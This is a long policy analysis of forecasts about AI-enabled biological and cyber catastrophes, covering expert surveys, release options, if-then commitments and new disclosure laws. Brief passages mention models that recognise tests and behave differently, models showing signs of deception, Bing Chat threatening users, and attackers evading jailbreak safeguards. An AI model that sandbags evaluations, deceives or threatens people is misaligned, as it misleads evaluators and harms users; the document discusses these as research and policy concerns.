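These incidents are evidence against the argument that AI succeeds only in artificial exercises. They also show how AI could cause damage without anyone intending an attack, a possibility that GovAI's model leaves out. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, since entering a few systems is much easier than disabling thousands.

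Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was certain that an attack of unprecedented scale would come: "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." Several others named water and electricity supplies as likely targets and tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected the attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because using the best available weapon on everyone at once would waste it. That reasoning applies well to states and organised criminals, but less well to a lone hacker who wants to cause chaos or show off.

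### What difference a model's release makes

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare three ways of releasing a model that had reached their milestone. A company could let anyone download it without safeguards. It could keep the model on its own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and add protections against jailbreaks. Or it could give four major software companies and three vetted security organisations unrestricted access for four months before making it open-weight.

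The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either restriction would lower the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected refusals and monitoring to stop mainly less skilled hackers. Capable groups might get around the protections, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Safeguards also cannot easily distinguish a criminal from a security researcher who asks the same question.

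Several respondents doubted that four months was enough time for defenders to deal with so many flaws, and some thought the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. But the release would do less harm if defenders had already fixed most of the flaws the model could find, so the value of a head start depends heavily on how quickly people install patches.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles the third option, but without a planned open release. It initially gave about 150 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described it as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. But the protection may be temporary even if Anthropic never publishes the model, because AISI warns that abilities now restricted may become more widely available. AISI also notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI to find flaws.

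### Why cyber dates differ from biological ones

Developing a cyberattack requires no laboratory, materials or manual skill, so a model can write an exploit, run it, revise it after a failure and try again within minutes. Success on a computer is therefore much closer to success in a real attack than it is in biology. Anthropic engineers with no security training got a finished exploit overnight, whereas novices in Active Site's biology trial gained no clear benefit from AI in eight weeks. Forecasters can reasonably give an earlier date for the ability to do serious harm with AI in cybersecurity than in biology, even if the same model is used for both.

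A working exploit can also be copied for free, so many attackers may end up using it. A patch can be copied for free too, and a software company can send it to hundreds of millions of computers in a day, far faster than any government could distribute a vaccine. The most dangerous period after a new cyber ability appears could therefore be short if people install the patches.

Cyberattacks also happen constantly, so forecasters can check whether losses, exploited flaws or the speed of intrusions are rising, and revise their estimates within months. In 2025, hackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% faster than the year before, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited by Axios. Biosecurity researchers have no comparable stream of data, because attempted biological attacks are rare and often secret.

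This advantage is smaller for catastrophes. Forecasters can learn little from thousands of ordinary intrusions about the chance of a worm that costs $100 billion, and they have few precedents for the most damaging worms beyond WannaCry and NotPetya. People can accept all the data from 2026 and still disagree about whether AI will soon cause a disaster or mainly increase everyday crime.

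## Why forecasters differ, and how their predictions have fared

Forecasters who accept the same evidence can still give very different probabilities. Some of the difference comes from whom researchers ask, how they word their questions and how they combine the answers. Two surveys of AI experts, conducted less than a year apart, illustrate this.

### Two surveys that seem to contradict each other

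The medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel give a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 if it comes at all. Multiplied together, these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by September 2030.

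Both surveys set the financial threshold at $100 billion, but the monthly panel set the death threshold at 50 and the second survey set it at a million. Almost any AI-enabled attack that counted in the second survey would also count for the monthly panel, which included accidents and other causes as well. The second survey's probability should therefore be lower, but it is higher.

The 16% is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't usually give the median of the products. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 10% chance of having happened by 2031. A second forecaster says 60% and 50%, and a third says 30% and 25%. Their forecasts for 2031 are then 9%, 30% and 7.5%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the median answers, 60% and 25%, gives 15%. The real panel's 16% could be too high or too low.

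Other differences between the surveys probably matter more. The 21% is a mean rather than a median, includes intangible harm, and applies only if nobody takes new measures against AI risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, and Saeri and colleagues suspect specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. The researchers also let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

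The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed may also have given high answers because they considered 24 risks one at a time. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks and above 5% for the rest. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and the survey never asked for a combined figure. But however strongly the risks are correlated, the combined chance can't be lower than the highest estimate for a single risk, 21.5%.

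The same experts ranked the risks differently when researchers asked for their three greatest concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among those concerns but twentieth by severity. Every expert could choose from all 24 risks when naming concerns, whereas only specialists had rated each risk's severity.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey expected AI to match a top virology team only after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey.

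Halstead and Righetti's respondents may have made a similar mistake about when AI could produce elite exploits. Their median dates ranged from 2029 to 2032. By July 2026, those dates looked late because of Claude Mythos, although no model had formally reached the milestone.

An older set of predictions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of those 38 questions were about AI test results. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results that AI achieved, and the superforecasters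 had given 9.7%.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with the Active Site trial. Parry and colleagues' 77 respondents predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three core laboratory tasks, but 5.2% did. They expected 12% of novices without AI to succeed, and 6.6% did.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
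| AI reaches the score it achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% chance | 7.2% chance | Happened |
| AI matches a top virology team | Mostly after 2030 | Mostly after 2030 | Happened by April 2025 |
| AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits | 2031 or 2032 | 2029 or 2030 | Undecided, but close in July 2026 |
| Novices with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 40% (virologists) | 16% | 5.2% |
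| Novices with only the internet who complete them | 30% (virologists) | 8% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the largest errors in their predictions about the trial, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the superforecasters. Only 17 virologists took part, so chance may explain some of the difference. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers at random, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

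The virologists mainly misjudged novices rather than AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Their median predictions rose from 30% without AI to 40% with it, a gain of a third, while the superforecasters' doubled from 8% to 16%. The virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closest to the trial's finding of no clear benefit.

So far, forecasters have underestimated how fast models improve and overestimated how much practical help novices get from them. This may be because developers can raise a test score by improving the model alone, while a laboratory result also depends on what a person can do by hand. In a loosely similar pattern, the participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI overestimated progress in building climate technology. For example, the superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million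 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The evidence for the second half of the pattern is limited to one trial with models from mid-2025. Forecasters may have overcorrected, and their prediction of 7% for a 2026 repeat could be as wrong as their forecasts of test scores. The pattern may not apply to hacking, which needs no manual skill.

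### Whether a good record identifies the right forecaster

The superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial and worst on AI progress. Across all the tournament questions with known answers, they and the experts were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Individual forecasters in both groups would have done better by assuming nothing would change or by extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still less accurate than extending the trend.

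The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. A forecaster can build a good record on these by nearly always giving a low probability. That is sensible, but the resulting record is little evidence of whether the forecaster would recognise the start of something new. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a "Lucretius problem," the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They think it makes analysts overlook some possible catastrophes altogether, so nobody assigns them a probability.

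The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. This finding gives no reason to trust alarmed forecasters more than less worried ones, and a regulator can't resolve the disagreement by choosing the people with the best short-term scores.

### What a range from 0.005% to 1% means

In the first forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, the median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the median is a poor summary because the interquartile range ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the risk stayed constant, the lower end would mean one such outbreak every 20,000 years on average, and the upper end one every 100 years.

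Experience would take a long time to settle the forecasters' disagreement. The chance of 30 years without an outbreak is 99.85% if the annual risk is 0.005%, and 74% if it is 1%. Thirty years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.35 to 1, while a single outbreak in 2028 would favour the higher estimate by 200 to 1.

Forecasts may differ partly because very small probabilities are hard to express. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites two surveys of the public. When researchers asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and gave examples of unlikely events, the answers were about a million times lower.

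A member of the Institute's staff replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who had often already thought about the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another reader pointed out that even a much smaller effect would matter. If the odds format lowered experts' answers only a hundredfold, a 1% risk would become 0.01%.

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, acknowledged in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." He said the tournament's figures could be too high or too low, but still thought it useful to publish them because people who debate policy rely on such estimates anyway and rarely state them.

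### Evidence and argument

After Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the trial's results and each other's predictions, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range of estimates narrowed noticeably. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results most accurately started with a lower median, which fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could do in a laboratory much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. This is reasonable, because the outbreak question also covered accidental releases, which may have nothing to do with novices or AI. Skilled attackers would also be a danger even if AI never helped novices.

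In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had four months to discuss their forecasts and could earn money for persuading others. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The final median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

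Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on long-term questions, where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted to discuss assumptions on calls because written comments seemed unsuited to such a complicated subject.

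Karger doubts that more discussion would have been enough. He told Rodriguez and Harris about a later project with 22 people, in which one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours, the participants understood each other's arguments but had barely moved closer. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but the best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

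The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster within 1,000 years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

These projects differed from the trial survey in subject and time horizon, so the comparison cannot prove that evidence persuades people better than argument. But the tournament's participants also saw each other's forecasts and hardly changed their own. That makes it more likely that the later group's forecasts converged because of the trial's results, and not just because participants saw other people's answers.

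### Professional background

Experts tend to compare AI with the technologies they know. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collected the views of more than a dozen biosecurity experts in about 2023. One had heard for 20 years that each new technology would enable anyone to become a bioterrorist, and because those alarms had been false, thought AI was going through the same cycle of hype. Another, judging AI by how quickly it was improving, said that work on designing new pathogens, which people had expected to take decades, might now take months or years.

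Some confident statements on both sides have held up poorly. One expert thought that anything a language model said could already be found with Google, which is hard to reconcile with the models' later results on troubleshooting tests. Another warned that within a year AI might be "incredibly skilled at creating bioweapons." More than a year later, developers were still unsure whether their models could meaningfully help a novice.

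Experts who seem to disagree may also be thinking of different tools. One interviewee dismissed fears about language models as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories" but worried about biological design tools, which could make current screening of DNA orders inadequate. A survey question about "AI" in general would not capture this distinction.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that they broadly saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Many had not studied the arguments they were judging, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The division between the tool and agent views is less useful for explaining views on terrorism, because an AI that obeys its user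 perfectly could still help an attacker.

The result can also depend on which experts researchers recruit. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work on preventing human extinction. Williams, who also led the biology survey, reports that the tournament had 14 experts on biological risk. Eight were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. These biological risk experts gave a 1.01% chance of human extinction from disease by 2100, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

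Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular causes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their estimates for these causes with their estimate of the total. The experts may also have been thinking of causes that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

### Incentives

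Some individual experts can gain from alarm, as AI companies and advocacy groups can. The interviewee who dismissed language models and worried about design tools seems to work on DNA screening, and called for government money to develop better screening software. The argument may still be right, and people who work on a problem are often the first to notice it. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the expert's interest shaped it.

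Sceptics have incentives too. A biologist whose research would face new restrictions, for example, has a reason to play down the danger. Concern for their reputation can also lead experts to understate or overstate the risk, because predicting a disaster that never comes may make them look foolish, while dismissing a danger before an attack could bring much worse criticism.

Forecasting tournaments are supposed to counter these pressures by rewarding accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this works poorly for catastrophes because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Someone who predicts the risk for 2100 will probably never receive a score. Questions about laboratory trials or the next year's cyberattacks give forecasters more reason to be careful, but these questions cover only part of the risk.

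### Vague questions, secret information and tests

Forecasters who agree on what happened in the past can still disagree about which events to count. According to Williams, some forecasters in the 2022 tournament wanted to include attempted or suspected biological attacks in the base rate, but most counted only events that would have met the question's exact terms. For most questions about biological weapons, that meant starting from a base rate of zero. Laboratory leaks were even harder to count, because scientists may never agree where an outbreak began. The organisers decided that an outbreak with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an event.

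Precise wording can create its own problems. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about government restrictions on AI releases, it counted only restrictions on a system's first public release. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so a forecaster could have predicted government intervention almost to the week and still received no credit.

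Secrecy makes some disagreements impossible to resolve in public. Officials who have seen secret reports of plots cannot explain why they are worried. They may also see mainly threats, and so overestimate how common these are. Researchers also avoid discussing some unclassified details that could help an attacker. Williams reports that the tournament's organisers kept its questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main debate for this reason. Participants gave their probabilities in separate surveys without written explanations, so nobody could challenge the reasoning behind the 84-fold gap.

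Developers' tests are also a less reliable basis for forecasts if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Such a model might refuse more often, or perform worse, than it would for an ordinary user. Forecasters may therefore disagree about a reassuring result, with some taking it at face value and others treating it as nearly worthless. The problem is greatest for tests of whether a model will assist an attacker. A very high score on a difficult virology test is harder to dismiss, because recognising the test would not give a model knowledge it lacks.

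## Acting early or waiting for evidence when dates are disputed

Regulators cannot tell which of these forecasters is right, and some protective measures take years to put in place, so they may have to start before anyone knows when the danger will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with help from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma." AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and researchers who accept its description of the problem disagree about what to do.

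### The case for acting early

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to regulate, provided the rules produce information. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but think it is a reason to hurry with rules on testing and reporting, because governments need those rules to get better evidence.

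They list 15 such measures. For example, governments could require developers to register new models, commission outside risk assessments, monitor how people use their models and report serious incidents.

Without rules that require companies to assess and report their risks, companies control much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Under such rules, a company couldn't protect itself by staying silent.

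Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence," and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. Researchers in 1965 could already compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, whereas there have been no AI-enabled epidemics to study.

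The argument is therefore a stronger case for disclosure than for limits on which models companies can release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, also recommends more transparency and reporting from leading developers.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up their ability to regulate before deciding whether to use it. They recommend secure channels for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers, not AI companies. They are concerned with AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but their point about preparation time also applies to biological and cyber weapons, because an agency can't recruit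 and train a team of testers in the week after an alarming result.

### The case for evidence first

People who want more evidence before governments act generally still want governments to do something. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy." They also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the article gives regulators no particular role in bringing about these measures. They add that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

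The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply with the advocates of early action. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers have, or a precise model, such as poker players can use. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They also think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

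One recommendation is to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological attacks, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it includes security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, so governments can justify them without agreeing on when AI could enable a catastrophic attack.

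Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that such limits can delay the spread of powerful AI by only a few months, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments would then have to keep tightening the limits. As an example of a restriction that went wrong, they cite the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually reversed the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

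A few months could still be valuable in cybersecurity, because most users of popular software install a patch within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. That time would help a government much less if it hadn't begun to screen DNA orders.

Resilience also requires legislatures, agencies and companies to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has a poor record of doing this. If building resilience takes years, this approach also requires governments to act years before the danger arrives.

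### Rules that apply when a test result appears

If-then commitments are meant to be rules that people with different forecasts can accept. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain ability, its developer must put certain safeguards in place, and delay release or further development until it has done so. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies work in much the same way.

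Karnofsky's main example is a commitment that takes effect if a model's advice would give someone without relevant expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person is assumed to have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting this advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

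People who disagree about when AI could enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks can still support the same rule, one that requires companies to test for this ability and add strong safeguards once tests find it. Someone who expects the ability next year would expect strong safeguards next year, while someone who expects it in 2060 would expect companies to do little more than run tests until then.

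It is hard to tell whether a model could enable a catastrophic attack. Nobody can run the most direct experiment, which would mean making and releasing a weapon, so developers test models on easier tasks. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close to it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when test results indicate that a model is near the threshold.

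A buffer reduces the chance of acting too late but increases the chance of acting unnecessarily. Gupta and colleagues recommend deciding before a study begins who counts as a novice, what tools the comparison group can use, and how large a gain matters. They also separate preliminary signals from confirmed findings, and a regulator could respond differently to each. A high score on a written test might trigger tighter security and more testing, while a ban on open-weight release might require a positive result in a laboratory trial.

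Regulators could instead set a risk threshold, a level of estimated harm they will not accept. This directly addresses what they care about, but harm is much harder to estimate than a model's abilities. For a scenario in which AI gives strong laboratory and operational coaching, Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from about 1,200 to 305,000. If the limit were 10,000, the central estimate would be above it and the low end far below, so companies and regulators could argue about the estimate every time a new model came out.

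Righetti's model converts test results into expected harm, so it offers a way to combine the two kinds of threshold. A regulator could use such an estimate once to choose the capability threshold, then test each new AI model only for that capability. Righetti thinks a risk of this size would justify targeted safeguards, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

In 2024, Karnofsky described if-then commitments as experiments and warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought the practices might be ready for regulation in about two years, which have now passed. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argues for introducing risk-management practices early and improving them through use, as companies do with AI products.

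### Why the median date is a poor guide

Suppose a national system for screening DNA orders takes three years to set up. A regulator deciding in December 2026 needs to know the chance that AI gives dangerous help before 2030. One forecaster might give a median date of 2034 and a 10% chance before 2030. Another, who is much less certain, might give a median of 2040 but a 25% chance before 2030. The second forecast gives the regulator a stronger reason to start now, even though its median is later.

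Waiting for evidence lengthens the period without protection. If AI has a 10% chance each year of becoming able to enable a catastrophic attack, the chance that this happens during three years of preparation is 27%. Waiting a year for better evidence before preparing raises it to 34%. With a 2% annual chance, the same delay raises it only from about 6% to 8%.

A rule that takes effect after a test result works best if the test's warning leaves enough time to build the safeguards. A company can add a working filter to a closed model fairly quickly, but it has to develop the filter first. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of finishing its safeguards in time. New laws and trained inspectors may take longer still, so a regulator may need to prepare them before any test gives a warning.

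It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. If a government delays a harmless model by six months, people lose six months of its benefits, which could include medical advances. If a company publishes a dangerous open-weight model, nobody can recall it. Mistakes with closed models are easier to correct, whether the safeguards are too strict or too weak. Anthropic, for example, loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards.

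Rules can be hard to reverse too. Companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to face the same costs, and agencies seldom ask for less authority. Legislators can reduce this problem by making a rule expire unless they vote to renew it.

### A worked example

In the biology survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus, the median expert estimated the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. If every such epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

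A regulator who doubts that AI can give this much help should multiply by the probability that it can:

expected deaths prevented per year = probability that the ability exists × 0.0085 × 100,000

To compare lives with costs, the table uses the value of $8.75 million per life that Righetti takes from a US government agency.

| Probability that the ability exists | Expected deaths prevented per year | Highest annual cost worth paying |
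|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | $0.74 billion |
| 50% | 425 | $3.7 billion |
| 90% | 765 | $6.7 billion |

Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million a year. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will have the ability and someone who sees a 90% chance would both find them worth the money. At $3 billion, the safeguards would be worth it only to people who put the chance above about 40%, and at $10 billion they would be too expensive for either person. These costs are invented, but they show that people whose estimates differ ninefold can still agree on a cheap measure.

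The calculation has several weaknesses. It treats the gap between two medians as the effect of the safeguards, and it relies on the survey's assumptions that the safeguards work as intended and that the strongest models stay closed. The survey also counted epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage but killed fewer than 100,000 people, so "at least 850" depends on an assumption about how severe an epidemic would be, as well as how likely.

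The 0.85 points are the combined effect of keeping advanced models closed, protecting them against jailbreaks and screening DNA orders. If screening alone gave a third of the benefit, someone at 10% could justify spending about $250 million a year on it, so a $200 million screening programme would only just be worthwhile. But the calculation includes no benefit from the safeguards if the ability does not exist, and screening could still stop an attacker who had no help from AI.

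The assumed size of the epidemic affects the result even more than the disagreement between 10% and 90%. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, 25 times the figure in the example. At that size, someone who says 10% would find the safeguards worth up to about $19 billion a year, so even the $10 billion version would be worth its cost under both beliefs.

### Very small probabilities

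Winter and Bullock say that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, virtually anything that slightly improves the outcome will be "cost-justified." Taken literally, this could justify almost any policy, since people can always imagine a larger disaster.

If someone treats human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, even the smallest probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calculations with infinite losses tend to produce absurd conclusions. The worked example avoids this problem because it uses a finite loss and counts the cost of the safeguards. At a 0.1% probability, the safeguards prevent less than one expected death a year and are worth only about $7 million. A regulator can likewise avoid the problem by using losses supported by some evidence and considering other uses for the money. Righetti notes that governments should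 weigh even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year against other health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

The example also partly answers the objection that nobody can know the right probability, because we need to know only whether the decision changes as the probability goes from 10% to 90%. But it can't show whether a policy makes the danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to AI could leave many companies dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw would affect them all. They compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. A better estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous would not justify a policy that increases the risk.

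### Poor tests and ignored warnings

A rule can take effect years earlier or later depending on the test it uses. A rule triggered when AI matches top virologists on a written test would have applied in April 2025, while one that required a clear laboratory benefit for novices would not have applied even after the Active Site trial.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Regulators therefore need to decide in advance what happens when results are unclear. One option is to adopt the default in Anthropic's 2025 policy and require stronger safeguards in doubtful cases. Protection would then not have to wait for slow testing, but companies would sometimes have to add safeguards that proved unnecessary.

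People may also ignore a warning or change the threshold for acting on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause AI development if models showed signs of deception. Models have since shown such signs, or come close, and developers have continued. The example is weak evidence that real commitments fail, because nobody had agreed to this one and its author chose the warning signs afterwards. But companies can weaken real commitments, as critics say Anthropic did when it revised its upper biology threshold. Regulators could prevent this by setting the thresholds themselves or requiring outside approval for changes.

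### Whether waiting improves the evidence

Better evidence can show that a costly rule is unnecessary. A regulator who had imposed expensive restrictions in spring 2025 based only on test scores would have had reason to reconsider them after the Active Site trial.

The worked example shows how much such evidence can be worth. Suppose the safeguards cost $3 billion a year and the regulator sees a 30% chance that the ability exists. The safeguards' expected benefit is $2.2 billion a year, so the regulator rejects them. If a trial could reveal for certain whether the ability existed, the regulator would adopt the safeguards only if it did, for a net benefit of $4.4 billion a year. There is a 30% chance of that result, so the information is worth about $1.3 billion a year, compared with the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost.

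Real trials don't give certainty, but one that provided 1% of the value of perfect information would be worth about seven times its cost in the first year.

This is an argument for funding trials, and it supports waiting only if someone is running them. A regulator can also introduce the cheap measures while the trials run.

### Competition and defensive research

Early rules may protect large companies from competition, because smaller ones can less easily afford lawyers and testing teams. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what process regulation would require. Governments can also exempt models developed with less than a certain amount of money or computing power. Spending and computing power are poor guides to danger, but if the rule only requires registration, including a harmless model just means some extra paperwork for its developer.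 Including it would do much more harm if the rule banned its release.

Exemptions for small developers also become riskier over time. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a model below the exemption limit may eventually be able to do what only the largest models can do today.

Restrictions can also slow defenders. A security researcher may need to ask for an exploit to test a patch, and a virologist may need information that could be misused. Companies can give verified researchers fuller access, but then the companies decide who qualifies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. Open-weight models avoid this problem and are especially useful to researchers with little money.

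A ban on open-weight release would therefore be among the early rules that sacrifice the most, even though it would prevent the mistake that is hardest to reverse. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the benefits people would lose, so a regulator can't easily compare that loss with the figures in the example. Karnofsky leaves the question open and suggests that some risks may justify stronger safeguards for closed models without justifying the loss of open ones.

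## What governments have done while experts disagree

By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that require AI developers to assess their models for dangerous abilities and disclose what they find. The US government had no comparable law, although in June it used export controls against two Anthropic models. American companies that sell synthetic DNA still had no general legal duty to screen orders. Some of these measures make sense only to someone who believes AI is already dangerous, while others make sense even to someone who expects no AI-enabled attack for decades.

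### Laws on testing and disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers expert-level help with biological weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker directs the model may therefore fall outside it.

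SB 53 lets each company choose the capability thresholds and safeguards in its safety framework, but the state can fine a company that breaks its framework. A company that makes an important change to the framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows a company to weaken a threshold as long as it discloses the change.

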